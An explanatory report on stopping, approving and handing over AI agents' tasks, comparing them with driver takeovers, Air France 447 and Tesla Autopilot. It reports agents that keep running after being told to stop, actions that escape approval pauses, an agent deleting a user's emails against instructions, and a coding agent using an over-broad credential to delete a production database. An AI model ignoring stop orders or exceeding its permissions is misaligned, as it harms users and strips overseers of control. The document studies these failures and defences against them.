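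Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed action so that long-running programs can survive crashes. Temporal did not repeat an action on resume, but a parallel action still took effect during an approval wait, and some actions took effect after a cancellation or a timeout. Khan does not count these as broken guarantees, because Temporal's documentation does not promise to prevent them, but they show that a system can recover well from crashes and still not pause reliably.

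Users have run into some of these failures. Khan found 13 relevant reports on the public issue trackers of three frameworks. Five were about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None of the parallel approval reports describes an action taking effect while a person was deciding, possibly because the person would have no reason to suspect it. The search is weak evidence of how common the failures are, since most users never file a report.

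### How often models trigger the first failure

A parallel action can escape an approval pause only if the agent proposes several actions at once. Khan tested whether four models do this, using three tasks that had produced the behavior in earlier trials and 300 runs per model. The workflow ran in LangGraph, with the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one.

The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. It happened whenever a model proposed the consequential action together with another tool call. LangGraph's scheduling of parallel work and Khan's arrangement of the workflow made that result almost inevitable. The total therefore mainly reflects how often these models combine actions on tasks chosen to encourage it.

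The pattern was much rarer on ordinary tasks. Khan watched GPT-4o and Claude work through τ-bench, a standard set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Both models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 cases they proposed at least one action that would need approval, and none of those cases also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 cases, but Claude never did.

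The task seems to matter a lot. Khan also tried five operations that each require two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team. GPT-4o proposed both changes at once in all 500 runs. Tasks that need multiple changes are not unusual, since the reference solutions for 60 of τ-bench's 165 tasks include at least two changes. All of the billing agent's work consists of paired changes.

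Most approval pauses probably work most of the time, partly because current models tend to take actions one at a time. A company that switches models, or turns on parallel tool calls to save time, could lose that protection without changing its approval settings.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate that every consequential action must pass through. When a tool is about to act, it sends the gate the name of the run and a key that identifies the action. The gate then applies these rules in order:

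1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still schedule actions at the wrong moment, but the tool does nothing until the gate releases them. With SoundGate in place, no action escaped in any of the 1,200 runs. Khan also tested whether the gate obstructed normal work. In 20 customer-service conversations, it released all 20 changes the agent tried to make, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

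These results hold only if every tool that can change something uses the gate. A tool that a developer forgets to connect will bypass it. Khan's stricter set-up uses the operating system to block all network connections except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of an unchecked action. Each action also needs a key that stays the same when the agent repeats it. If the agent generates a new key for every attempt, the gate can't recognise duplicates.

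If the gate is down, tools must refuse to act, so the gate has the same drawbacks as any monitor that fails closed. An action can also wait indefinitely for a decision unless a company adds a timer that rejects it after a set time.

For the billing agent, someone would have to mark both the cancellation and the new charge as needing approval. If they mark only the new charge, the gate releases the cancellation, and the customer can still end up with neither charge. Even with both marked, an engineer could approve one and reject the other, because the gate handles each action separately.

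A reliable stop can also hinder repairs. Once someone cancels a run, the gate blocks all its later actions. This prevents a late request from cancelling a 31st charge, but also prevents the agent from restoring the first 30. Restoring them would require a different run, which the gate treats separately.

### Asking an agent to stop

Operators often try to stop an agent by sending it a message, which leaves the model to decide whether to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how agents respond when told to stop. Each agent was given a routine server health check, which involved reporting the disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then writing a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands and return control to its operator.

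Munirathinam first tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the 40 trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half. Neither model stopped in any trial. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the health check.

The channel did affect whether the agents mentioned the notice. They acknowledged it in their final reports in all 20 trials where it came as a message and in none of the 20 where it came in command output. In the message trials, the agents tended to finish the work and then report that someone had asked them to stop.

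When the notice appeared in command output on the same server task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a related experiment, the server displayed a notice banning automated access as the agent connected, and GPT-4o-mini refused to begin work in all 20 trials. An agent that reliably obeys a ban before starting may therefore still ignore an order to stop once it has started.

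Munirathinam then enforced the stop in the surrounding software, using a small program that scanned each tool result for the notice and ended the agent's run as soon as it appeared. In a simulated task, the program stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, and it ended none of the 60 runs that contained no notice. The design guaranteed that the agent would stop once the program detected the notice, because the model had no chance to decide. When the same six models received the notice without this program, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of those stops. The other five models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 trials.

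These experiments count an agent as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. This is an important limitation because the standard that Munirathinam wrote for the notice allows an agent to complete "the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". If the billing agent received the notice while 30 customers were on neither service, created their missing charges and then stopped, it would count as a failure, just like an agent that carried on through the remaining batches.

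This probably did not distort the results of the health check. Its commands only read information, so the agents had nothing to make safe, and the OpenAI models finished the job. For an agent that makes changes, a better test would record whether each later action completed or reversed unfinished work, or began something new. The enforced stop prevents the agent from completing or reversing unfinished work, so it would leave the 30 customers without a charge.

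### Results from newer models

Tests that include newer models give mixed results. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) put 12 agents through 1,072 simulated scenarios in which another model played a user who pressed them to behave unsafely. A model that read each whole episode judged that the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of cases on average. Failures to respond properly to an interruption were among the less common problems. Across all categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were each unsafe in fewer than 10% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B in more than 80%.

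Claude Haiku 4.5 did well in these scenarios but stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials when Munirathinam only asked it to. The source of the request may explain part of the difference, because developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output, where an attacker could have planted them. A model that ignores a request to halt in tool output may therefore be doing what its developers intended. An operator who wants an agent to stop should use a channel that the agent has reason to trust, and preferably one that doesn't depend on the model.

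*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by interrupting them partway through tasks on websites to add, correct or withdraw part of a request. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, completed about 55% of tasks after the user added a requirement, and the three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. The comparison runs never received the new requirement, so these figures don't show how much of the failure was due to the interruption and how much to the difficulty of the task itself.

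*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents stop by themselves when an earlier stage of an analysis has failed. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, stopped correctly in 23% of such cases. When told that a justified stop would count as completing the task, it stopped correctly in 79%, but the share of sound analyses it correctly continued fell from 82% to 67%. Even with these instructions, 12 of the 13 agents stopped correctly less than half the time.

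Deciding to stop is a different skill from obeying an order to halt, because the agent has to recognise the problem itself. Giving GPT-6 Astra permission to stop made it much better at stopping when it should, but also made it stop needlessly more often. Giving that permission would make sense for an agent whose stops cause only delay, but not for one whose stops strand customers.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

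In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, could not stop an agent that was deleting emails from Yue's inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat. Yue had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue then connected the main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

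The main inbox was much larger, and the conversation became too long for the model. OpenClaw then compacted the conversation, replacing its earlier parts with a summary. Yue said the instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. The agent began deleting emails. TechBriefly reported that it deleted more than 200, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

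Yue sent messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a post in which Yue described rushing to the Mac mini that hosted the agent "like I was defusing a bomb". Ending the program on that computer finally stopped the deletions. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

The wording of Yue's messages may have been part of the problem. Intelligibberish (2026), a minor website, reports them as "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". At the time, OpenClaw had a stop command that worked outside the conversation with the model. But OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the command responded only to "/stop" or to a single word such as "stop" or "abort", sent alone. If the reported wording is right, none of the messages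 would have triggered it, and OpenClaw would have treated them as ordinary conversation.

A test release soon afterwards expanded the list of phrases that end a run, which now includes "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). This helps, but a frightened user may still type something that is not on the list. A stop button avoids this problem, provided that its signal reaches the computer running the agent.

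Both of Yue's safeguards depended on text in a conversation. An approval gate outside the model would have held each deletion for approval even after the summary dropped the instruction. Stopping was clearly the right fallback here, because each deletion was a separate action and an earlier stop would have saved emails without leaving anything half done.

### Restarting the work

Rules about stopping cover little of what should happen next. Standards for automated cars similarly cover reaching a minimal risk condition more than leaving one. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws and other governance documents from several countries and finds binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

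Software may resume a task before anyone has considered these questions. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), a version from September 2026 continues eligible interrupted tasks after a restart. This is convenient after a power cut, but someone who has shut down a misbehaving agent needs to know whether restarting the program will also resume the task.

Before resuming the billing migration, someone has to find out which changes took effect, including any that did so after the stop, and check whether the reason for the stop still applies. If the engineer cancelled the run because the amounts were wrong, an agent that resumes exactly where it left off will create more wrong charges.

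The agent that resumes the work is often not the one that began it, or no longer has the earlier conversation. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a new agent gains from knowing what its predecessor did. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which an agent fixes a fault in real code. An agent running on a Qwen model began each task, and they interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, its first test result, and its first change following a failed test. This gave 181 interruption points.

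At each point they froze the files and gave the task to a successor, which received either the files alone or the files with a complete log of the earlier work, a free-form summary, or structured notes. The notes had fixed headings, such as which files had changed, what the last test had shown, what remained uncertain and how risky it would be to undo the work. Three models served as successors, for a total of 2,172 runs.

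The table gives the median number of events in a run (agent actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Complete log | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
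| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

Any record of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the text the models had to process by 42% to 63%. With only the files, a successor had to work out why the code had changed and rerun tests that its predecessor had already tried. The complete log saved the most events, even though it made the successor's first prompt about nine times as long as either kind of notes did.

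The effect on success was smaller. For Qwen and Gemma, the improvement from either kind of notes was not statistically significant. The overall percentages also include 61 interruption points where the first agent had already fixed the fault and the successor only had to avoid breaking it again. At the 110 points where the work was unfinished and nothing that worked before had broken, successors with only the files solved between 13.6% and 23.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Even with the best form of record for each model, they solved only between 23.6% and 28.2%.

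Records helped more when the first agent had seen a test fail and had begun to fix the problem. The files then contain a partial correction but no explanation. In these cases, the best record raised the share of tasks solved by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral. This suggests that an agent should record failed attempts as well as completed steps, since a successor cannot easily reconstruct the failed attempts from the work itself.

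In the experiment, the files did not change between the interruption and the handoff, and a successor could repeat a test without harming anyone. Both conditions made the handoff easier, and neither holds for the billing migration. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the records as historical evidence and check them against the files. That check matters more when the notes may be out of date or an action may have taken effect after the agent wrote them.

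All the successors in this study were AI agents. The median starting prompt with a complete log was about 87,000 characters, which a model can take in at once but a person would need roughly an hour to read. The study therefore shows that good records help another agent resume the work, but not which kind of record would help an engineer who has to take over quickly.

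## Driver takeover: how long it takes and how it fails

The fourth premise of the argument for lower autonomy is that the person who receives control can use it in time. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on drivers. The driver of a Level 3 car may read or watch a film, but is expected to take the wheel again within seconds when the car signals.

Car safety standards already rely on the premise. ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in a car's electronics, describes the risk of a hazard as

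R = F(f, C, S),

where f is how often the hazard occurs, S is the severity of the harm, and C is controllability, the ability of the people in danger to react correctly and in time. An engineer can therefore rate a fault as less risky if a driver would probably correct it. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, point out that this assumes a driver who is always involved in controlling the car and aware of the situation. Automation weakens both assumptions.

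### From the request to the first action

A takeover usually begins with a takeover request, such as a spoken message and a symbol on the dashboard. The driver has to notice it, look at the road, understand the traffic, decide what to do and act. These stages overlap, so a driver's hands can reach the wheel before they have worked out what is happening.

A driver taking over can see the road without understanding the situation. In Karakaya's example, a vehicle ahead slows down. It may be a single slow vehicle, which calls for a small change of speed, or the end of a traffic jam, which calls for hard braking and a warning to the drivers behind.

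Researchers usually report the takeover time, which runs from the car's request to take over to the driver's first deliberate input. An input commonly counts as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%. The time budget is how long the driver has after the request before the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle.

An often-cited simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013) shows how the times for the early stages add up. The table combines times from Karakaya with those from Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2026) review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*.

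| Average time after the request | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.69 s | 0.94 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.45 s | 1.79 s |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |

The cars were travelling at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres a second. With the 5-second budget, the average driver began to act about 97 metres before the obstacle. A car at that speed stops in about 70 metres under hard braking at 8 m/s², but needs about 139 metres at 4 m/s², so the average driver could stop in time only by braking hard.

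### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of these experiments. It combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

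The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study to separate causes. Four of the comparisons below (closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and signal type) each come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
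| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

Drivers given a larger time budget, meaning more warning, take over more slowly. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating a driver's ability to respond from the motivation to respond. With time to spare, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. A fast response may mean only that the situation was urgent, so a car whose drivers take over quickly is not necessarily safe.

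Holding a device delays a takeover much more than watching a video on a mounted screen, partly because moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving the request. The researchers recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent.

In the researchers' statistical model, a driver with a visual task and an urgent request takes 2.15 seconds to take over on an empty road. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and having to allow for other traffic raises it to 2.58. The model multiplies these effects, so a driver dealing with both would take about 3.25 seconds.

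The effect of practice makes the overall average less reliable. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. An owner whose car requests a takeover twice a year will respond more like a participant on the first attempt than on the second. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

### Unhurried takeovers

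Most of these experiments put an obstacle in the road. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examines the more ordinary case of a car handing back control without an emergency, such as before a motorway exit. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) while either watching the system or reading. Every 30 to 45 seconds, the car prompted them to take control or give it back, and they were told to comply only when they felt safe.

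Drivers who were watching took a median of about 4.6 seconds to resume control, and those who were reading took about 6.1. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Stanton's advice that designers accommodate the full range of times instead of the average. In the same article, Eriksson warns that a lead time of about seven seconds, taken from studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during routine handovers.

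Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) then tried a similar procedure on real motorways in *Transition to Manual*. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 in England, with a safety driver beside them. The median time to resume control was 3.08 seconds, compared with 4.56 in the simulator, and the slowest takeover took 15.41 seconds.

This suggests that simulator studies may overestimate takeover times, but the two groups differed in other ways. The road drivers had completed extra training for insurance purposes and had been told to monitor the Autopilot display. They could take over by braking or steering, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet.

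Eriksson and colleagues also found a strong correlation between road and simulator times, which they treat as support for simulator research. But they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that a driver who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road.

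### From touching the wheel to driving well

A driver who has begun to steer may still be driving badly. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed how 37 people drove in a motorway simulator during the minute after the automation switched off. All of them had used the simulator before.

In one drive, the system returned control to the driver every six minutes. In another, it returned control whenever eye-tracking cameras detected that the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. After a minute of manual driving, the automation came back on.

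In both drives, participants made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds. Corrections then rose sharply, and the car's position in the lane varied more. Steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre.

Drivers watched the road more steadily and kept their lane better when the automation returned control at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away. In the second case, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their attention remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of a predictable handover, because the second system was designed to switch off when drivers were distracted. Merat and colleagues add that switching the automation off every few minutes would be an impractical way to keep drivers attentive.

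The drivers in this study stayed on a motorway with gentle curves while their steering settled, and unsteady steering is not the same as a crash, so the 40-second figure does not mean that every driver needs that much warning. But a designer can infer little from a three-second takeover time about whether the driver could handle a lorry pulling out in the tenth second.

### How much warning drivers need

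Most drivers in these studies manage the takeover if they get reasonable warning. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Damböck and colleagues, drivers given eight seconds' warning did not perform significantly differently from people who had driven manually throughout. Liang and colleagues report that more warning time generally leads to steadier driving and fewer accidents, up to a point.

They propose setting the budget for each situation with a simple formula:

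time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds over ten experiments, and the recommended budget included a buffer of 6 seconds. One team tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the team's limit.

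The time budgets recommended in the review run from 5 to 15 seconds. They partly reflect what each team chose to test, because an experiment with budgets of up to 7 seconds can't show that drivers need 12. In eight of the 11 experiments in the review's table, the team recommended the longest budget it tested or a longer one. For example, in a 2024 experiment with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds, the team recommended 15.

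Warning too early may also cause trouble, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve and then worsen as warning time increases. They describe this pattern only qualitatively and do not identify a general turning point.

Whatever budget a designer picks, the slowest drivers matter most. Takeover times typically have a long tail, and a log-normal distribution is a reasonable approximation. The share of drivers who need longer than a budget B is then

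P(T > B) = 1 − Φ(ln(B/m)/σ),

where m is the median takeover time, σ measures the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose m is 2.5 seconds and σ is 0.5. About 2% of drivers will miss a seven-second budget. If distraction doubles the median to 5 seconds and the spread stays the same, 25% will miss it. Doubling the typical time makes late takeovers about 13 times as common.

### When the driver does not respond

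A car with its own fallback can depend less on the slowest drivers. UN Regulation No. 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The system issues one before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or when something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks or a load fallen from a lorry.

According to Karakaya, if the driver does nothing, the warning escalates after 4 seconds at the latest, and the car can start its minimal risk manoeuvre once 10 seconds have passed. The whole sequence takes about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h.

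In the log-normal example, 8% of the distracted drivers would still not have responded after 10 seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car would then begin to brake for them. This makes a late response much less dangerous than it would be if the automation switched off, as it did in many takeover experiments. It also means the safety of the handover depends partly on how safe the stop is.

The driver can take over during the manoeuvre in several ways:

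- by steering with enough force for long enough
- by holding the wheel and braking or accelerating
- by holding the wheel while the system detects that the driver is paying attention

The system may block an input that would cause an imminent collision.

Drivers do intervene even when the car could stop by itself. Karakaya ran a video survey and three simulator experiments and concluded that drivers intervene mainly because they would prefer a different manoeuvre from the one the car performs. Stopping behind an obstacle can seem unreasonable to a driver who thinks there is room to go round it. Intervening is especially risky once the manoeuvre has begun, because the driver and the car may steer in opposite directions.

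One of the experiments compared letting drivers intervene with blocking them. Blocking stops a driver from swerving into a car they haven't seen, but also from correcting the automation's mistakes. Another tested a head-up display designed to help drivers decide. Karakaya found that such support can reduce the risk of collision in some circumstances, for example when it accounts for traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

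### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

People find it hard to keep watching for a rare fault, and they lose the skills they need to take over if they no longer practise them. Yet a takeover often demands more skill than routine work, because something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

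Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. Karakaya divides it into a loss of skill and a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. Giving the driver more time to respond to a takeover request can help them regain awareness, but not a skill that has faded over several years.

The experiments above mostly test awareness over short periods. Their participants were alert volunteers who knew the study was about automated driving, and many received several takeover requests within an hour. Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used simulators, and only five used real cars. A few experiments have tested tired drivers, but none of these experiments resembles a driver's first request after a year of uneventful commuting.

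### Air France 447

Airline pilots are a harder test of Bainbridge's argument because they train for failures. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05.

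| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The pilot flying says that he has the controls |
| 2 seconds | He pulls the nose up sharply |
| 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The co-pilots say that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute | The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, then starts to fall |
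| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

This was an excellent takeover by the measure used in driving research. Within about two seconds, the pilot noticed the alarm, announced that he had control and moved the stick. But he didn't understand what was happening. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot needed to lower the nose to recover, but he mostly kept pulling it up.

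The cockpit displays gave him little help. No message explained that the speed sensors had iced over. One message mentioned a maximum speed, which the BEA thought the crew could have misread as a sign that they were flying too fast. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed became too low for the computers to treat the sensor readings as valid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

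Bainbridge's point about skill also applies here. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. The sensor fault lasted only about a minute, and the crew then had more than three minutes with working speed sensors, so the problem was not simply a shortage of time.

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings and the crews kept control, so the accident does not show that such handovers usually fail. The autopilot could not have safely continued using false speeds. A useful fallback might have held pitch and engine thrust steady while the crew diagnosed the fault, since that is close to what the pilots' procedure required.

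### Handing over at the last moment

Automation can also hide a growing problem until it is nearly too late. Bainbridge warned that a control system may keep compensating for a fault, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the system reaches its limit.

This happened on Comair Flight 3272, which crashed near Detroit in January 1997, killing all 29 people on board. Ice had built up on the wings, and the aircraft began to roll to the left. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to compensate, but no alarm warned the pilots that it was having difficulty. It disconnected only when the aircraft had banked beyond 45 degrees. Less than two seconds later, the bank had reached 140 degrees, well past vertical.

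The pilots received control so late that even a quick and correct reaction might not have been enough. An alert at 25 degrees, the steepest bank the autopilot would normally command, could have given them several more seconds.

In 2022, NHTSA described something similar in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. In 16 crashes, Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in a second. Even the fastest average in the 129 takeover studies was 0.69 seconds, which covers only the time to begin an action.

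The finding led some people to suspect that Tesla had designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame the driver. NHTSA did not conclude this. Tesla says its safety statistics count any crash in which Autopilot was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so switching off at the last second would not keep a crash out of them.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so its drivers were supposed to be supervising and did not need a takeover request to act. Where video was available, NHTSA found that a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. Yet in the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

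Eight seconds is within the range of time budgets that researchers recommend, but their experiments measure from a takeover request. Here the drivers got no request and had to notice that the car was not going to stop. A longer time budget could not have solved this, because a system can't warn the driver about a hazard it has not recognised. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the alerts that tell drivers to pay attention. Stronger alerts may help drivers supervise the car better, but they do not help the car recognise a parked fire engine sooner.

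## Handing an AI agent's unfinished task to a person

A driver who takes over from a self-driving car has only seconds, but can see the road and knows how to drive. An engineer who takes over a half-finished billing migration may have until the invoices go out, but can't see the state of 1,000 customers' charges at a glance and may never have moved a customer between the two billing services by hand.

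### How far the driving comparison goes

A person who leaves an agent to work alone loses track of the task, much as a driver watching a film loses track of the traffic. Some products try to prevent this by making the user watch. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 22 agent systems, describes a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise the agent directly while it handles something sensitive, such as a banking website. The paper warns that users may still be complacent or distracted while watching.

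Requests for help also come suddenly, usually because something unusual has happened. An engineer whose agent has handled every migration for a year will be out of practice when the agent hands over the hardest one, as Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" would predict.

The biggest difference is how much time the person has to take over. If the billing agent stops between batches, it hardly matters whether an engineer takes one hour or three to understand the situation, so the fourth premise is easy to satisfy. But an agent can also do serious damage in less time than a driver typically gets to respond to a takeover request.

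Other differences make the handover harder. Drivers have learned to drive, while the person who receives an agent's task may never have done that kind of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The history of the task may also be too long to read through, like the logs in the "Handoff Debt" experiment, which would take a person about an hour to read. And a car's controls are in front of the driver, but an engineer may have to wake a colleague to get a credential.

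One person may also supervise several agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes opening three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed. Suppose an engineer supervises four agents and needs 20 minutes to sort out each handover. The waits are short if the agents run into trouble at different times, but if all four lose the same credential at once, the last one waits an hour before the engineer looks at it.

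### Incidents in which people could not regain control

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, used 695 published incidents from 2016 to 2026 to study how people and agents fail each other. They found 950 candidates among the 3,754 records in two public collections, checked the news reports behind each one, and kept the cases in which a deployed agent had failed someone who used or encountered it. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot.

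Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions into types and revised the types over more than sixteen rounds. They also classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or observed. One incident could involve several types of failure.

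| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
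| Someone could see the problem but had no time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Authority given for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
| The user comes to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 types occurred at both levels. The 60 cases with no time to intervene most clearly challenge the fourth premise, and 54 of them involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. It used a credential issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it.

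Nine seconds would be a reasonable time for a driver to respond to a takeover request. Here nobody received a request, so an engineer who happened to be watching would have had to notice the command, understand it and stop it in that time. A handover after the agent had started would have been useless. Requiring approval before the deletion might have prevented it, and a credential that could only manage domains would have.

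In the 42 cases of failed intervention, somebody tried to stop the agent or pass the problem to a person. Many of the low-autonomy cases involved chatbots, such as Replika companions that kept making sexual advances after users rejected them. The high-autonomy cases include the OpenClaw inbox deletion and an Australian telecommunications company's bot that kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

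These are counts of published incidents. They don't measure how often handovers fail, because handovers that go well rarely make the news. The search also missed some relevant incidents. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that about 230 were missing in all. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so the two columns partly compare newer products with older ones.

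Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form failures take but not whether they occur. Their data can't rule out that lower autonomy prevents failures, because all 12 failure types could still appear even if it prevented nine failures out of ten. They also classify an agent that proposes actions for a user to approve as highly autonomous, so an agent that switched from running automatically to asking before each step would still count as highly autonomous.

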